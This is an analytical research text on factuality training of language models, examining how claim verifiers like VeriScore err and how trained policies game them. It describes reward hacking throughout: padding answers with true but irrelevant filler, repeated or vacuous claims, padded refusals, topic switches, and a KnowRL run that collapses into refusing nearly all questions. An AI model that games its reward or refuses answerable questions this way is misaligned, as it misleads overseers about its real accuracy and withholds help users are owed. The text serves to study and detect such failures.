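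Wrong rejections have a larger effect on the scores. The base model's biographies have a VeriScore precision of 35%. If the pooled confirmation rates applied to them, the annotators would find support for about 0.97 × 35% + 0.35 × 65%, or 57%, of the claims. The methods that produce long answers score between 28% and 34% on biographies, so wrong rejections would change the score by far more than the methods differ from one another. A method could gain several points just because VeriScore wrongly rejects fewer of its claims. The FactTune medical results have the same ambiguity.

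### Why the audit leaves drift open

Amatya and colleagues report the confirmation rates for all six variants together, so the three or four wrong acceptances could be spread across the variants or could all come from FactGRPO. If they all came from FactGRPO, between 12% and 20% of its accepted claims with a consensus label would be false, depending on how many of the 25 or so it had accepted received one. The pooled figure would be 3% either way.

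A breakdown by variant would help only a little. Finding no errors among 25 accepted claims would still be compatible with a false share of 11%, since a sample of 25 would contain no errors about one time in 20 at that rate. The audit could easily miss the false share more than tripling, from 3% for the base model to 10% for a trained one.

The training runs were also short. FactGRPO, the only method rewarded by VeriScore, ran for 400 steps, about 11% of the published number, and changed only a small set of added weights (a LoRA adapter) instead of the whole model. In the first run, the average reward hardly rose, with values of 0.704, 0.704, 0.686, 0.741 and 0.718 over successive blocks of 80 steps. A second run, which added a relevance term to the reward, had similar results and produced the model used in the main comparison. Because training barely improved the reward, the model had little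 opportunity to learn to exploit VeriScore.

The other methods don't provide the missing evidence. In those with a separate supervised stage, the optimisation after that stage changed precision and F1 on long answers by less than three points, and none of the changes was statistically significant. Training with FAITH did change the answers drastically, to about three words for biographies, but it didn't use a claim verifier. Amatya and colleagues ran each method's training once and labelled claims only from the finished models.

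As in VeriScore's original validation, the annotators judged claims against the retrieved search results. If a policy learned to repeat errors that appear on many websites, VeriScore would mark them as supported and the annotators would agree, so these verdicts would not be counted as mistakes in the audit.

The audit also covers only the claims that the software extracted. Two scoring runs on the same responses produced identical lists of claims less than half the time. If extraction dropped a false statement or merged it into a harmless claim, the annotators would never have seen it, whereas the raters in the FactTune study could have counted it.

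### The same claims checked against Wikipedia

Amatya and colleagues partly addressed the problem of web errors by changing the evidence. They kept the biography claims and the verifier model but replaced the search results with passages from the subject's article in a 2023 copy of English Wikipedia. They did this for the 489 prompts where the subject had an article and every method had given an answer.

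Precision fell by about 20 points for every method that writes long answers. Wikipedia supported only about two fifths of the claims that web search had supported, while web search supported nearly all the claims that Wikipedia did. Web search may have supported many false claims, or the Wikipedia articles may omit many true details about people's lives. Omissions seem likely to account for much of the drop, since a short article can't confirm every award or school, but the comparison cannot establish how much.

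The order of the methods is more informative. FactGRPO scored slightly below the base model with web evidence and significantly above it with Wikipedia. If training had mainly taught it to exploit loose web evidence, its score would probably have been high with web evidence and lower with Wikipedia, the stricter source. This is mild evidence against that kind of exploitation in that one short run. But FactGRPO may just write more of the basic facts that encyclopedia articles include.

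The human audit found the verifier's verdicts less accurate when it used Wikipedia than when it used web search. Among claims on which both annotators agreed, they confirmed 76% of the "supported" labels it gave using Wikipedia and 97% of those it gave using web search, though the verifier model was the same. The Wikipedia verdicts therefore shouldn't be treated as ground truth.

The Wikipedia passages were only 25-word excerpts retrieved by keyword matching, so fragments that mentioned the right person and topic may have misled the verifier. (The consensus set for Wikipedia is also smaller, at 142 claims.) A verifier's false-support rate therefore depends on its whole pipeline, and a developer who replaces the search engine with cached documents to speed up training can't assume that an earlier human check still applies.

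### Gains that only models have graded

Other results on trained models were not checked by human raters. Chen, Asai and colleagues used an all-or-nothing reward that cut the number of claims per biography by more than half. Their October 2025 paper reports that the share of claims counted as incorrect fell from 76.2% to 45.8% for Qwen3-8B, with GPT-4.1 extracting the claims and the smaller GPT-4.1 mini judging them.

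This evaluation is at least more independent than grading the model with its own reward. The training verifier, Qwen3-32B, checked only for contradictions. The evaluation uses a different model to check whether evidence about the person supports each claim. This standard is stricter because an answer no longer benefits when the evidence doesn't address a claim. A trick that worked only on the Qwen verifier would probably fail in this evaluation. A false claim could still pass if both models judge it plausible or find it in their sources.

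The evidence in *Only Say What You Know* is more circular. The method trains a model to mark each step of its reasoning as reliable or unreliable and to base its answer on the reliable steps. VeriScore supplies the reliability labels for the training data, and GPT-5 rewrites the example answers to remove or tone down content from the unreliable steps. In a quality check on 1,000 examples, also scored with VeriScore, the rewriting raised the average score from 67.8% to 79.8%.

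Removing claims that VeriScore had rejected should raise the VeriScore result, whether or not the rejections were right. The check confirms that GPT-5 followed its instructions, but it doesn't measure how many of the remaining claims were wrongly marked as supported or how many of the deleted claims were true. The 65% confirmation rate in the audit by Amatya and colleagues suggests that a considerable number of the deleted claims could have been true. In a further check, GPT-5 found 96% of the rewritten answers fully supported by the original reasoning and answer, but this tests whether material was added, not whether the answers are true. The paper's main text reports no human ratings, and its main factuality results also come from VeriScore.

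The same paper retrained several models with the all-or-nothing reward as a baseline, and the benefit was uneven. Average F1 over five benchmarks rose from 65.6 to 65.8 for Qwen3-8B and from 61.5 to 68.1 for Llama-3.1-8B. F1 penalises answers with few supported claims, so these scores don't necessarily contradict the large fall in incorrect claims that Chen, Asai and colleagues measured. But neither result was checked against human labels of the trained models' claims, so the size of the real improvement is uncertain even for the model that appears in both studies.

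## How quickly does verifier error grow during training?

The human checks of factuality training covered only finished models, so they can't show how fast a claim verifier's errors build up during training. Researchers have measured error curves mostly in rubric grading, in which a verifier decides whether an answer meets each criterion on a list written for that question. These studies take the correct verdict from one or more stronger models, not from people.

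A rubric verifier might check whether a medical answer states that plasma volume rises more than red-cell mass during pregnancy. A claim verifier has no list of required statements and judges whatever claims the answer makes. The two verifiers can make different kinds of errors, so how quickly error grows in one is only a rough guide to how quickly it grows in the other.

### Wrong credits under a weak and a strong verifier

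*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, May 2026) reports the most detailed curves. The study comes from Scale AI, a company that supplies AI training data. The main policy was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, trained with GRPO on 12,519 medical prompts in some runs and 19,806 science prompts in others. The reward was the weighted share of criteria that the training verifier judged met.

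The four main runs differed only in their prompts and their verifier. Two used GPT-4o-mini, which is cheap but fairly inaccurate, and two used the more accurate and more expensive GPT-OSS-120B. Mahmoud and colleagues chose these verifiers by having each candidate grade the untrained policy's answers and comparing its verdicts with the majority vote of a reference panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6.

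| Run | Agreement with panel before training | Wrongly credited | Wrongly rejected | Exploitation rate during training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine, weak verifier | 82.9% | 10.3% | 6.8% | 39% rising to 65% |
| Science, weak verifier | 75.8% | 19.8% | 4.4% | 63% rising to 75% |
| Medicine, strong verifier | 92.1% | 4.8% | 3.2% | 15–21%, no upward trend |
| Science, strong verifier | 92.1% | 5.5% | 2.4% | 19–28%, no upward trend |

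Each row's agreement and errors add up to 100%, so the two error columns are shares of all criteria. They are therefore lower than the equivalent of a false-support rate, which would be a share of only the criteria that the answer fails to meet. The panel's scores suggest that the untrained policy met roughly 30% of the criteria. If so, the weak verifier accepted about 15% of the unmet criteria in medicine and 28% in science.

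The last column is the study's main measure. Mahmoud and colleagues saved a checkpoint every 25 iterations, had each one answer the same 300 test prompts, and looked at the criteria that the training verifier credited at this checkpoint but not at the previous one. Then

exploitation rate = weight of newly credited criteria that all three panel models reject / weight of all newly credited criteria

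A rate of zero would mean that every new credit had the approval of at least one panel model. Mahmoud and colleagues treat the rate as a lower bound because one model's acceptance is enough to clear a credit. The closest measure for claim verifiers is the share of newly supported claims that are false.

With the weak verifier, the rate rose by 26 percentage points in medicine and 12 in science. When Mahmoud and colleagues repeated the medical run with 14B and 32B versions of the policy, the rate again began near 39% and rose by about 25 points, although the panel judged that the larger models also met more of the criteria.

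The starting error rates give a baseline for these figures. If the untrained policy met 30% of the criteria, about 31% of the weak verifier's credits in medicine were wrong before training, and a little over 40% in science. For the strong verifier, the figure is about 16% in both. Selection alone, with fixed verdicts and a 0/1 reward, would leave this share unchanged. The strong verifier's new credits were wrong about as often as its old ones, or slightly more often in science. The weak verifier's new credits were wrong more often from the first measurement, and the difference then grew. (The comparison is rough because the baseline uses the panel's majority vote and the exploitation rate its unanimous verdict.)

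The panel's scores show no real improvement after step 200, although the reward from GPT-4o-mini kept rising throughout training. In the medical run with the weak verifier, the reward computed from criteria that all three judges accepted rose from 0.246 before training to 0.365 at step 200, and was 0.360 at step 450. In science, it rose from 0.302 to 0.353 by step 200 and was still 0.353 at step 450.

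Mahmoud and colleagues also tested the medical checkpoints on HealthBench, a benchmark of health conversations with criteria written by physicians, using GPT-4.1 as the grader. Under the weak verifier, the score rose from 0.214 to 0.293 at step 200, then fell to 0.277 by step 450. They describe this as a loss of 25% of the gain, but it is about 20% by the scores they list. Under the strong verifier, the score reached 0.319 at step 350 and ended at 0.316. The weakly supervised model still finished well above its starting point, so the main harm from the extra 250 steps was wasted training.

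Mahmoud and colleagues compared the panel's verdicts with those of medical and science experts on about 3,200 criterion-level labels per field. On macro-F1, which averages a judge's performance on met and unmet criteria, panel members scored between 79.4 and 81.3, the strong training verifier about 80, and the weak one 76.3 in medicine and 74.5 in science. Because the strong verifier agreed with the experts about as well as the panel members did, some of the credits counted as wrong in its runs may be the panel's mistakes. The answers the experts labelled came from GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo. Nobody checked the panel against people on the trained policy's answers, so its accuracy on them is in doubt, as the verifier's is.

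### Could the exploitation rate rise without more exploitation?

The denominator of the exploitation rate shrinks when the policy stops improving. The policy writes new answers at every checkpoint, so some criteria gain credit and others lose it by chance even if the policy hasn't changed. A verifier that judges borderline answers inconsistently adds to these random changes.

Suppose chance produces 100 new credits in every window of 25 iterations, and the panel rejects 65 of them. If the policy also makes 65 genuine improvements in an early window, the exploitation rate is 65/165, or 39%. Once the genuine improvements stop, the rate is 65/100, or 65%. These made-up numbers reproduce the medical curve even though exploitation stays constant at 65 rejected credits per window.

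The published scores allow a rough check on whether random changes could explain the rise in the exploitation rate. In medicine, the panel's reward rose by about 0.027 per window over the first 50 iterations. To explain the whole rise in the exploitation rate, random changes would have to give new credit to about 4% of the rubric weight in each window, which is quite possible for separately sampled answers. If they gave new credit to 10%, they would raise the rate only from 51% to 65%, about half the measured increase.

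The science run is harder to explain mainly by a lack of real gains. The panel's reward hardly moved in the first 50 iterations (from 0.302 to 0.307) and rose fastest in the next 50, so on that explanation the exploitation rate should have started close to its ceiling. Instead, it began at 63% and ended 12 points higher. These scores come from one answer to each of 300 prompts, so small differences between them may be noise.

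The growing gap between the training verifier's reward and the panel's reward is stronger evidence of exploitation. Random changes remove credit about as often as they add it, so they can't keep widening the gap over hundreds of iterations. Part of the gap comes from criteria on which the panel was split, but the rest must come from accumulated wrong credits. The 32B run also supports this. Its exploitation rate rose about as much as the 7B policy's, although its panel reward peaked only at the final checkpoint, step 400, and the 7B policy's peaked at step 250.

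The flat curves under the strong verifier are weaker evidence than they seem. HealthBench scores had nearly stopped rising by step 300 in the medical run, so if a lack of improvement alone could raise the exploitation rate, it should have risen in that run too. But few of an accurate verifier's random credits are wrong, so the expected rise would be only a few points. The measured rate fluctuated by up to five points, which is enough to hide most of that rise.

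The number of wrong credits grew during training with the weak verifier, but the rise from 39% to 65% overstates how much faster the policy was finding them. The proportion of each kind of mistake, such as accepting half of a two-part requirement, stayed nearly the same throughout. Each configuration had only one training run, so the curves don't show how much the timing would vary between runs.

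The exploitation rate would be harder to apply to a claim verifier than to a rubric. A rubric has the same criteria at every checkpoint, but each new answer contains its own claims, so a claim may have no earlier verdict to compare. Amatya and colleagues found that VeriScore often extracts different claims when run twice on the same response, so some claims would look new even if the text had not changed.

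### Refusals in a factuality run

On factual questions, the clearest measurements of speed show how fast the model's answers change, not how fast the verifier's error grows. While trying to reproduce KnowRL, Amatya and colleagues recorded how often the policy refused to answer. KnowRL normally begins with a supervised stage, but they also ran it without one, using the learning rate from the original paper.

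| Fifth of training | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals, no supervised start | 7.2% | 14.2% | 33.7% | 93.1% | 96.8% |
| Refusals, with supervised start | 0.2% | 0.2% | 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.2% |

The reward explains why refusing was attractive. A correct answer earns 2, a wrong answer −1 and a refusal 1. If the policy has probability p of answering correctly, an attempt has an expected reward of

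2p − (1 − p) = 3p − 1

which is greater than 1 only if p is above 2/3. A policy that knew its own chances would refuse the harder questions and answer the rest. In the run without a supervised start, the policy ended up refusing almost everything.

The early figures would have been a poor forecast of later refusals. The odds of a refusal doubled between the first and second fifths of training and tripled by the third, then rose about 26-fold between the third and fourth. The policy still attempted most questions 40% of the way through training, but almost none in the last fifth.

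The learning rate mattered as much as the supervised start. KnowRL's released code uses a rate ten times higher than the paper's, and with the code's settings the policy refused 65% of questions in the first fifth of training and nearly all in the second. Adding the supervised stage at that higher rate delayed the collapse until the third fifth but didn't prevent it.

The grader recognised these refusals correctly, and the reward function credited them as specified, so they aren't verifier errors. But they show that a policy can change nearly all of its output within one training run. Refusals can also make scores misleading. On 500 questions from SimpleQA, a test of short factual answers, KnowRL's released model refused 93% of the time, against 10% for its base model. Its correct answers fell from nine to two, but its accuracy rose from 2.0% to 5.7% because the method's accuracy score excludes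 refusals.

### When a planted bias takes hold

A verifier's real blind spots are usually unknown, which makes it hard to say when a policy began to exploit them. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, got around this by adding a bias of their own. They trained Qwen3-4B, another small open model, with the reward

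biased reward = clean score + α·b

where the clean score comes from an ordinary rubric judge, b is 1 if a second judge finds a chosen feature in the answer and 0 otherwise, and α is 0.5 in the main experiments. The features were certain words, blessing phrases, self-praise and a fixed answer format. Wang and colleagues tried each of them on two sets of prompts, HealthBench and the instruction-following set VerInstruct, which made eight settings.

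The study dated the onset of exploitation to the first step at which the biased reward had diverged from the clean reward and the feature had become common among the highest-scoring answers. It tried 12 combinations of thresholds and used the most frequent onset step, so that the result would not depend on a single arbitrary threshold.

| Rewarded feature | Onset on HealthBench | Onset on VerInstruct |
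|---|---|---|
| Blessing phrases | step 68 | no exploitation seen |
| Certain words | step 91 | step 116 |
| Fixed format | no exploitation seen | step 301 |
| Self-praise | step 460 | step 478 |

A check at step 200 would have found nothing wrong in five of the eight settings, but in three of those five the model later exploited the bias. The onset can also be hard to date. For the fixed format on VerInstruct, estimates ranged from step 301 to step 443 across the 12 threshold combinations.

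Wang and colleagues link the timing to how often the feature appeared in good answers during the first 60 steps. They divided the odds of finding it in a successful answer by the odds for an unsuccessful one. This ratio was between 0.91 and 1.09 in the three runs with onsets before step 120, but 0.53 and 0.57 in the two self-praise runs. They suggest that ordinary training also reinforces a feature that accompanies good answers, so the policy soon produces it often enough to earn the bonus regularly. Six runs are too few to establish this firmly, but it agrees with the arithmetic experiments of Egashira and colleagues, in which rare trigger phrases associated with poor answers became even rarer.

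After onset, exploitation usually spread quickly. The share of answers with the feature rose by at least 40% over the next 100 steps in every run but one. The exception was the fixed format, which took about 140 steps to go from 20% to 30% of answers whether α was 0.3, 0.5 or 1. This feature was probably hard for the policy to produce, since it succeeded in only 66% of attempts when asked for it directly, compared with at least 95% for the other features. A stronger bonus could make onset earlier but had little effect on how quickly exploitation then spread.

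The model that began exploiting a bias earlier scored higher on HealthBench than the one that began later. The untrained model scored 42.8, and a model trained without any bias scored 47.4. The model that began exploiting blessing phrases at step 68 reached 43.2, while the one that began praising itself at step 460 fell to 36.1. For factuality training, this means that when a policy finds a blind spot gives little indication of how many false claims will follow.

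These results depend on a deliberately simple bias, a fixed bonus triggered by one recognisable feature. A claim verifier's mistakes may depend on the topic, the wording and the search results together, so a policy might take longer to learn their pattern, or might never find one that it can apply generally.

### Why step counts do not transfer between runs

The best-known curves of this kind are older and come from reward models. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a large reward model in place of human judgement and called its scores the gold reward. They trained smaller reward models on the large model's preferences, then optimised policies against the smaller models. As optimisation continued, the gold reward rose and then fell, while the smaller models' scores kept rising.

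They plotted the gold reward against d, the square root of the KL divergence between the trained policy and the starting one. For best-of-n sampling, which draws n answers and keeps the one with the highest score, the curve was

R(d) = d(α − βd)

and for reinforcement learning it was

R(d) = d(α − β log d)

Here R is the gain in gold reward over the starting policy, and α and β are constants fitted separately for each method and reward model. R peaks at d = α/(2β) for best-of-n and at d = exp(α/β − 1) for reinforcement learning. For reinforcement learning, R returns to zero at e times the peak distance, so the policy would lose its entire gain at about 7.4 times the KL divergence that gave the best result.

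Later work found similar curves elsewhere. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted the reinforcement-learning formula to DPO and related methods, with GPT-4's preferences as the gold measure. A simple quadratic in d fitted about equally well, so the exact shape is uncertain. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, added the amount of training data. In their account, the achievable gain grows roughly as

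√(min{log M, K})

where M is the number of comparisons used to train the reward model and K is the permitted KL divergence. Ten times as much data would therefore extend the useful KL budget by only about 2.3. This could apply to a learned verifier such as the truthfulness reward model of Li and colleagues, although its training data consists of labelled claims rather than comparisons. A verifier that retrieves evidence and was never fitted to a set of comparisons has no obvious M.

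These formulas don't include the number of training steps. Gao and colleagues found that without a KL penalty, KL divergence grew roughly with the square of the step count, so d grew roughly in proportion to the number of steps. The rate depends on the run's settings, including the learning rate and the number of answers used for each update. A KL penalty slows the growth. In their experiments, it had much the same effect as stopping training early, though they warn that this result may be sensitive to other settings.

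HealthBench scores under the weak verifier peaked at step 200. If d had grown in proportion to steps, the formula for reinforcement learning would predict a loss of 57% of the gain by step 450, but the measured loss was 19%. Mahmoud and colleagues used a small KL penalty, so the policy may have moved away from its starting point more slowly than the calculation assumes. Alternatively, rubric rewards may follow a different curve.

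Within one training method, KL divergence is a better measure of progress than the number of steps. Gao and colleagues found that policies of 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters reached their best gold reward at almost the same KL divergence. But reinforcement learning needed a much larger KL divergence than best-of-n for the same improvement, and they advise against using it to compare methods. Large changes in style can increase the divergence without affecting the reward, while a small, targeted change can alter a policy's behaviour and add very little divergence.

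The amount of text in a "step" may also differ greatly between studies. The medical runs of Mahmoud and colleagues made five passes through 12,519 prompts in roughly 475 iterations, with 16 answers per prompt, or about 2,100 answers per iteration. Amatya and colleagues put a full FactGRPO run at about 3,706 steps for 3,706 prompts, with four answers each, which suggests one prompt per step. If so, their shortened run of 400 steps rewarded about 1,600 answers in total, fewer than a single iteration of the medical runs.

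## Do trained models change topic and claim type, and are the new claims false?

A policy can raise its score with a claim verifier without learning more about the subject of the question, by writing about a related subject on which it is more accurate or by making general statements that are nearly always true. Both have happened in factuality training. The added claims seem to be mostly true, so this problem differs from a verifier accepting false claims, although the two can overlap.

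### Rewarding precision alone

Chen, Kulikov and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with different combinations of their three reward terms (precision, detail and relevance). They scored the trained models' answers to six sets of prompts with VeriScore and had GPT-4o compare each answer with the base model's.

| Reward | Precision | Supported claims per answer | Unsupported claims per answer | Win rate against base model |
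|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50% |
| Precision | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail (λ = 0.01) | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
| Precision and relevance | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |
| All three (λ = 0.01) | 67.1% | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8% |
| All three (λ = 0.1) | 67.0% | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7% |

Rewarding precision alone raised precision by almost 25 points, but GPT-4o preferred the base model's answers more often than not. Adding the detail term to the reward raised precision further and cut the trained model's win rate against the base model to 36.9%. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues examined the answers and found that the model had added general statements that were correct but less relevant to the question.

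In an extreme case from one of their early experiments, the model was asked who Leon Wildes is. It replied that he is an immigration attorney and that details of his work were not readily available, then gave many correct facts about immigration law.

The table also gives some idea of which claims each reward adds. Without the relevance term, adding the detail term came with 8.3 more supported claims per answer and 0.4 more unsupported ones, so about 95% of the net addition was supported. With the relevance term, it came with 3.8 more supported claims and 2.0 more unsupported ones, so about 66% of the net addition was supported. This makes sense if general statements are more likely to be supported than further details about the subject.

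However, going from 30.0 to 38.3 supported claims increases the detail term by only about 0.002, while the precision term increases by about 0.04. The policy could have earned nearly all of the combined increase without any reward for detail, so chance differences between training runs may explain part of the contrast.

Chen, Asai and colleagues saw a similar change when they trained Qwen3-8B with a VeriScore reward. The share of incorrect claims in its biographies fell from 76.2% to 51.7%, but its score on AlpacaEval, where a language model judges answer quality, fell from 54.7 to 42.2. They describe models exploiting this reward by adding irrelevant facts and by replacing informative details with trivially true, high-level statements. The smaller Qwen3-4B's AlpacaEval score fell much less, from 41.7 to 38.4.

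### True claims that do not answer the question

A filler claim is a supported claim that does not answer the prompt. If the claim is true, the verifier has judged it correctly, and the fault is that the reward gives it as much credit as a relevant claim.

The invented answer from the first section has 40 claims, 28 true and 12 false. We can add 20 true filler claims that the verifier accepts.

| | Original answer | With 20 filler claims |
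|---|---|---|
| False claims | 12 | 12 |
| False supports | 3 | 3 |
| Reported precision | 30/40 = 75% | 50/60 = 83% |
| True precision | 28/40 = 70% | 48/60 = 80% |
| False-support rate | 25% | 25% |
| False share of supported claims | 10% | 6% |

The longer answer still contains all 12 false claims. True precision rises along with reported precision, so padding would raise the score even with a perfect verifier. A developer who tracked what share of the claims marked as supported are false would even see an improvement.

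With the precision term F/(T+1), the original answer scores 30/41, or 0.73. Adding one more filler claim raises this by about 0.006, deleting a rejected claim raises it by 0.018, and replacing a rejected claim with an accepted one raises it by 0.024. Filler gives the smallest gain, but the policy can add it repeatedly, and doing so requires no knowledge of the subject.

### How much filler does the untrained model write?

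Amatya and colleagues had a language model label each claim as relevant or irrelevant to the prompt. For each method that writes long answers, they found filler in 178 to 223 of 490 biographies (36% to 46%). FactGRPO was at the bottom of that range.

They also found that the FactGRPO reward of a biography rises with the number of filler claims in it, and conclude that the model can exploit the reward this way. The opportunity is real, but the correlation is partly built in, because filler claims are supported by definition and every supported claim raises the precision term. To tell whether training increased the filler, one has to compare the trained models with the base model. The number of supported claims that disappear when irrelevant ones are removed gives the average amount of filler per answer:

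| Model | Filler in biographies | Filler in Alpaca-Fact answers |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 1.4 of 12.0 supported claims (12%) | 4.0 of 19.9 (20%) |
| FLAME | 0.9 of 10.6 (8%) | 3.7 of 18.2 (20%) |
| FactAlign | 1.3 of 11.7 (11%) | 3.7 of 18.1 (20%) |
| KnowRL | 1.3 of 11.3 (12%) | 3.9 of 20.8 (19%) |
| FactGRPO | 1.1 of 10.1 (11%) | 4.4 of 17.6 (25%) |

The untrained model writes about as much filler as the trained ones. The only visible increase is with FactGRPO on Alpaca-Fact, where filler rises from 20% to 25% of supported claims. This training run was short, so a full run might produce a larger increase.

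The relevance labels probably exaggerate the amount of filler. Where the two human annotators in the audit agreed, they confirmed 99% of the "relevant" labels but only 55% of the "irrelevant" ones.

The audit also gives rough evidence that few of the accepted filler claims are false. Amatya and colleagues balanced the sample, so about 61 of the roughly 122 accepted claims with a consensus label were probably labeled "irrelevant". Even if all three or four wrong acceptances were among those 61, only about 7% of the irrelevant claims would lack support.

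### Filler in place of a refusal

The most striking examples of filler come from the first FactGRPO run, which left out the relevance term. When the model was prompted for a biography of Diego Suarez, a garden designer, its response began and ended with a statement that it had no information about him. The middle of the response was a general description of how garden designers consider climate, soil and appearance, with Gertrude Jekyll, Russell Page and Piet Oudolf listed as well-known examples.

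The precision term for this answer was 0.93, the score for 13 supported claims out of 13, or 13/(13+1). A plain refusal contains no claims, so it would have scored 0/(0+1) = 0. When the policy has no information about a person, a padded refusal may be the highest-scoring answer it can give.

Other answers in the same run followed this pattern. For a humorist called Shaolin, the model described the Shaolin Temple in China and earned 0.84. For Alexandre Hohagen, it explained the origins of the first name and surname and earned 0.75.

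Chen, Kulikov and colleagues would reply that their relevance term solves this problem. In their ablation, it raised the win rate from 43.5% to 54.4% and lowered precision by only 1.6 points. The number of supported claims hardly fell, so the model did not simply write less. But GPT-4o was the only judge, and a win rate measures overall preference, not the amount of filler.

Amatya and colleagues repeated their run with the relevance term and found no measurable benefit. Filler went from 1.1 to 1.0 claims per biography and from 4.8 to 4.4 per Alpaca-Fact answer. The judge rated the trained model's answer better than the base model's in about a third of cases, which added 0.03 to an average reward of about 0.3. This is weak evidence against the term, because the run was so short that there was little for the term to correct.

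The size of the bonus, at most 0.1, may matter more. If the policy attempted a real biography of Diego Suarez and the verifier accepted 9 of its 25 claims, it would score 9/26, or 0.35, and 0.45 with the full bonus. The padded refusal would still score 0.93. The bonus can change the ranking only when two answers to the same question have similar precision, so it should discourage padding in ordinary answers more than in answers about obscure subjects.

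One of the published results fits this prediction. On Factory-Hard, a set of prompts chosen to be difficult, supported claims per answer rose from 7.8 to 20.2 with the relevance term in place. The trained model won 47.1% of comparisons there, the only win rate below 50% among the six sets. On biographies, though, the base model's precision was almost as low as on Factory-Hard, and the trained model won 59.8% of comparisons.

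### Repeated claims and claims that say nothing

Repeating a safe claim can also raise precision. In *CORE*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tested how far this could raise FActScore results. They wrote a few biographies by hand in two bad styles, one full of obvious statements and the other repetitive. They then used Mistral-7B-Instruct to generate many more in each style and tuned models to imitate them.

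Mistral's ordinary biographies scored 54.0%. After tuning, its biographies scored 83.0% in the uninformative style and 78.0% in the repetitive style. GPT-2, a much weaker model, scored 82.2% in the uninformative style but 35.4% in the repetitive style, perhaps because a model has to know at least one fact about a person to repeat one.

In another experiment, Jiang and colleagues took normal biographies and made about half of the supported claims false. When they added enough trivial or repetitive sentences to the corrupted biographies, these scored higher than the originals.

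Their remedy, Core, filters the claims before the verifier sees them. It looks for the most informative set of claims in which no claim implies another. The informativeness of a claim c is

w(c) = min over h of −log P(c | h)

where h ranges over statements that are true of almost any subject, such as "this person exists", and P is a model's estimate of how likely c is given h. A claim that follows from one of these statements has a probability near 1 and a weight near zero. With Core, Mistral scored 49.6% in its ordinary style, 36.2% in the uninformative style and 21.9% in the repetitive one.

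The experiment shows that the weakness exists, but not that training with a reward would lead models to exploit it, because these models imitated text that people had designed to inflate the score. Duplicates matter less in ordinary text. *DnDScore* (2024) used Core to remove them and found that FActScore changed by less than two percent for most ways of extracting claims, and by almost four percent for one. Training can also reduce repetition. When Amatya and colleagues retrained Google's gemma-2b with FactAlign, the share of answers that repeated a sentence at least three times fell from 33% to 19%.

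However, VeriScore counts duplicate claims. From a FactAlign biography of Jessie Mae Brown Beavers, it twice extracted the claim that she was a community leader, once with "a" and once with "an", and accepted both. If the verifier wrongly accepted a duplicated claim, that one mistake would count as two false supports.

Some extracted items aren't claims. From a FactGRPO biography of the singer Mindy Smith, VeriScore extracted three bare song titles and labelled them supported. It rejected the list's introductory sentence, which did make a claim (that she had released several singles). A title is neither true nor false, so labelling it supported inflates reported precision but isn't a false support.

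### Changes in length, detail and refusals

Some factuality rewards lengthen answers and others shorten them. In the main run of Chen, Kulikov and colleagues, answers became much longer early in training and then levelled off. The all-or-nothing reward of Chen, Asai and colleagues made answers shorter. The retrained FactAlign model wrote fewer words per answer (593, down from 705) but made more claims per 100 words (10.0, up from 7.7). Its unsupported claims increased faster than its supported ones.

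FAITH shortened answers the most. *FAITH* (2026) uses training questions with short reference answers. In the reproduction by Amatya and colleagues, the average biography shrank from 274 words to 3 during the supervised stage, before any reinforcement learning. Answers this short contain so few claims that precision depends mainly on how answers with no claims are scored. On Alpaca-Fact, FAITH's precision was 10% when answers with no claims counted as zero and 78% when they were excluded.

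A model can also keep its answers long but make them less specific. When asked about Bellevue Hospital in New York, the base model of Chen, Kulikov and colleagues named a founder, an exact founding date and a figure for annual emergency visits. The trained model gave only a founding year and called the emergency department one of the busiest in the city. Its answer left out the invented details, but it also included the obvious statement that a major medical centre is equipped to handle emergencies.

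Being less specific is often the right response to uncertainty. *Conformal Linguistic Calibration* (2025) rewrites uncertain claims to be more general and finds that factual accuracy rises as specificity falls. *Answer Only as Precisely as Justified* (2026) warns that vagueness alone can make a weak system look trustworthy and recommends reporting specificity with precision.

Hedging has been measured more directly in image captioning. *ClaimDiff-RL* (2026) trains a captioning model with a reward based on individual claims. Removing a penalty for ambiguous language raised the rate of hedging expressions from 0.89 to 1.75 per 100 words. Hedging in factual answers might not change in the same way.

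How often a trained model refuses to answer depends heavily on the reward. "I don't know" doesn't contradict any document, so it earns full reward under the method of Chen, Asai and colleagues. Their trained Qwen3-8B declined to answer 55% of the questions in PopQA, a test of short factual answers, and its accuracy on the rest rose from 22% to 40%. KnowRL's refusal collapse had a similar cause.

The FactGRPO model of Amatya and colleagues changed in the opposite direction on SimpleQA, refusing 41% of questions compared with 81% for the base model. Correct answers rose from 3.4% to 5.2% of all questions, while wrong answers rose from 15% to 53%, so most of the additional answers were false. This conclusion doesn't depend on a claim verifier because SimpleQA has reference answers.

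But the online reward didn't cause this change, because the model had almost the same results after the supervised stage alone. In that stage, it learned to imitate the answers with the highest VeriScore precision out of ten samples, which probably included few plain refusals. On TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions, the same model refused more often than the base model, so the supervised stage didn't make it answer more often in general.

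### When a change of topic produces false support

The filler in an answer about Rangi Te Kanawa from the first FactGRPO run is close to false support. The model called Rangi a New Zealand singer, said it had found little about them, and suggested that the user might mean Kiri Te Kanawa. It then gave facts about Kiri: she is a soprano, was born in Gisborne in 1944, and has sung with the Metropolitan Opera and the Royal Opera. The answer's precision term was 0.67.

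A claim that names Kiri can be true, and a "supported" verdict on it can be correct. But if the answer had switched to Kiri without saying so, or the claim extractor had taken "she was born in 1944 in Gisborne" to be about Rangi, the claim would be that Rangi Te Kanawa was born in Gisborne in 1944. A web search for that claim would probably return pages about Kiri, with the same surname, year and town. A verifier that overlooked the first name would accept the claim, producing a false support.

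The audit's rule about namesakes would have caught such a case, but Amatya and colleagues do not report whether any of the wrong acceptances were of this kind.

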